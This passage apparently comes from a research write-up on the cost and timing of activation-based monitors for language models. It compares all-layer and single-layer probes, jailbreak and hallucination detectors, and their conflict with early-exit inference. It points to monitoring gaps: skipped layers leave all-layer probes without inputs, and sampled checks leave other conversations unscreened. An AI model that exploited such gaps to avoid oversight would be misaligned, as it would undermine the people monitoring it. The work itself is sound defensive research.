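The larger ACT-ViT grid needs five times the storage, but with Qwen2.5-7B it raised AUROC by only 0.003 on TruthfulQA and 0.012 on TyDiQA, which is within the variation between runs. The answers had at most 64 tokens, so much of the 100-token grid was padding. Once LOTUS has learned its compression, it could shrink its data much further, to 896 numbers per answer, or about 0.2 GB for the whole dataset.

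Storage is also why Anthropic advises recomputing activations when training all-layer probes. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving stored activations took far longer than generating them again. If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and a disk delivers 5 GB per second, recomputing one token's activations in Qwen2.5-7B takes 38 microseconds. Loading them takes 40 microseconds for all 28 layers but only 1.4 for one layer. Saving activations is therefore much faster for a single-layer probe. For an all-layer probe, the two methods take about the same time, and slower storage would make recomputing faster. Recomputing also takes less time per probe if researchers train several on the same fresh activations, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

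Labels may still cost more than hardware when experts have to write or check them, and all-layer probes tend to need more of them.

### How late the alarm comes

A monitor that reads every layer can't finish until the last layer has run, whereas a probe at the middle layer can raise an alarm half a forward pass earlier. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, the probe saves 10 milliseconds. Waiting for enough tokens causes a longer delay: at this speed, a monitor that needs 16 suspicious tokens before its average crosses the threshold takes 320 milliseconds, whichever layers it reads.

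Stopping halfway through a forward pass can save more time when the prompt is very long. If the model needs ten seconds to process the prompt, a probe at the middle layer can stop a harmful request after five. But few requests are harmful, so the total saving is small.

A monitor that reads every layer can still act before the user sees the next word. In "The capital is Sydney", the model chooses "Sydney" from the last layer's activations at "is", so the activations at "is" from every layer are available before "Sydney" appears. The model computes the activations at "Sydney" only after it has chosen the word and fed it back in. A hallucination probe that scores each word by its own activations is therefore one token late, even if it reads only one layer. The system can make up for this by holding back the latest token, which delays the start of the answer by 20 milliseconds but doesn't slow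 the rest. If the monitor runs on another processor and its scores arrive five tokens late, the system can hold back five tokens instead.

### The conflict with early exit

Early exit saves computation by skipping later layers, but a whole-depth monitor needs the activations from those layers. Suppose a version of Qwen2.5-7B with early exit stops at layer 14 for an easy token. An all-layer probe then lacks half its inputs. Computing the other 14 layers just for the probe would take about 6.5 billion operations, more than 30,000 times as many as the probe itself uses, and would cancel the saving from early exit.

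Filling the gap with copies of the last computed activation doesn't solve the problem, because all the displacements above the exit would be zero and the prediction would appear to settle at the exit layer or earlier. A monitor based on step length or settling depth would then partly measure the exit rule, and it would miss the later changes it is meant to find. In the earlier example, a six-layer model switches from Sydney to Canberra at layer 5. If it exited at layer 4, it would output Sydney, and the monitor would have no evidence that the model was about to correct its answer.

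Linear probes are easier to adapt. The running score s has a value at every depth, so an operator could train the probe to work with partial sums and set a separate threshold for each exit layer. A single-layer probe below the earliest exit needs no change. Another option is to run all the layers on a random sample of conversations, which keeps most of the compute saving but leaves the other conversations without a full-depth check. Any of these would need testing on a model that uses early exit, because the tokens that exit early have confident predictions and may not resemble the rest.

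### Screening all traffic or reviewing flagged cases

Linear probes use little enough computation to screen all traffic, whether they read one layer or all of them, as long as they compute their scores inside the model. Attention probes that combine tokens with a running average are suitable too. The jailbreak detector MTK is also suitable, even though it compares each prompt with 1,600 stored ones at every layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this would take 320 MB of memory and about half a billion operations once per prompt, or about 3% of the computation the model uses for a single token. A logit lens limited to a few candidate words also uses little enough computation, but it only suits tasks where somebody can list the candidates beforehand.

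The LSTM on displacements, ACT-ViT, the ICR Probe and a logit lens with the full vocabulary are better suited to reviewing flagged cases. An operator can keep the text and run it through the model again instead of saving activations. This is faster than generating the text was, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. If screening flags 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe does, rerunning those conversations adds about 5.5% to the model's work. Applying a logit lens with the full vocabulary at every layer would raise the added work to 16.5%, but limiting the lens to 1,000 candidate tokens would keep it below 6%.

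A second language model that reads the flagged text can do the same job. When Kramár and colleagues combined their single-layer probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a slightly lower error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. A whole-depth monitor would be worth using at the review stage only if it caught cases that the second model misses.
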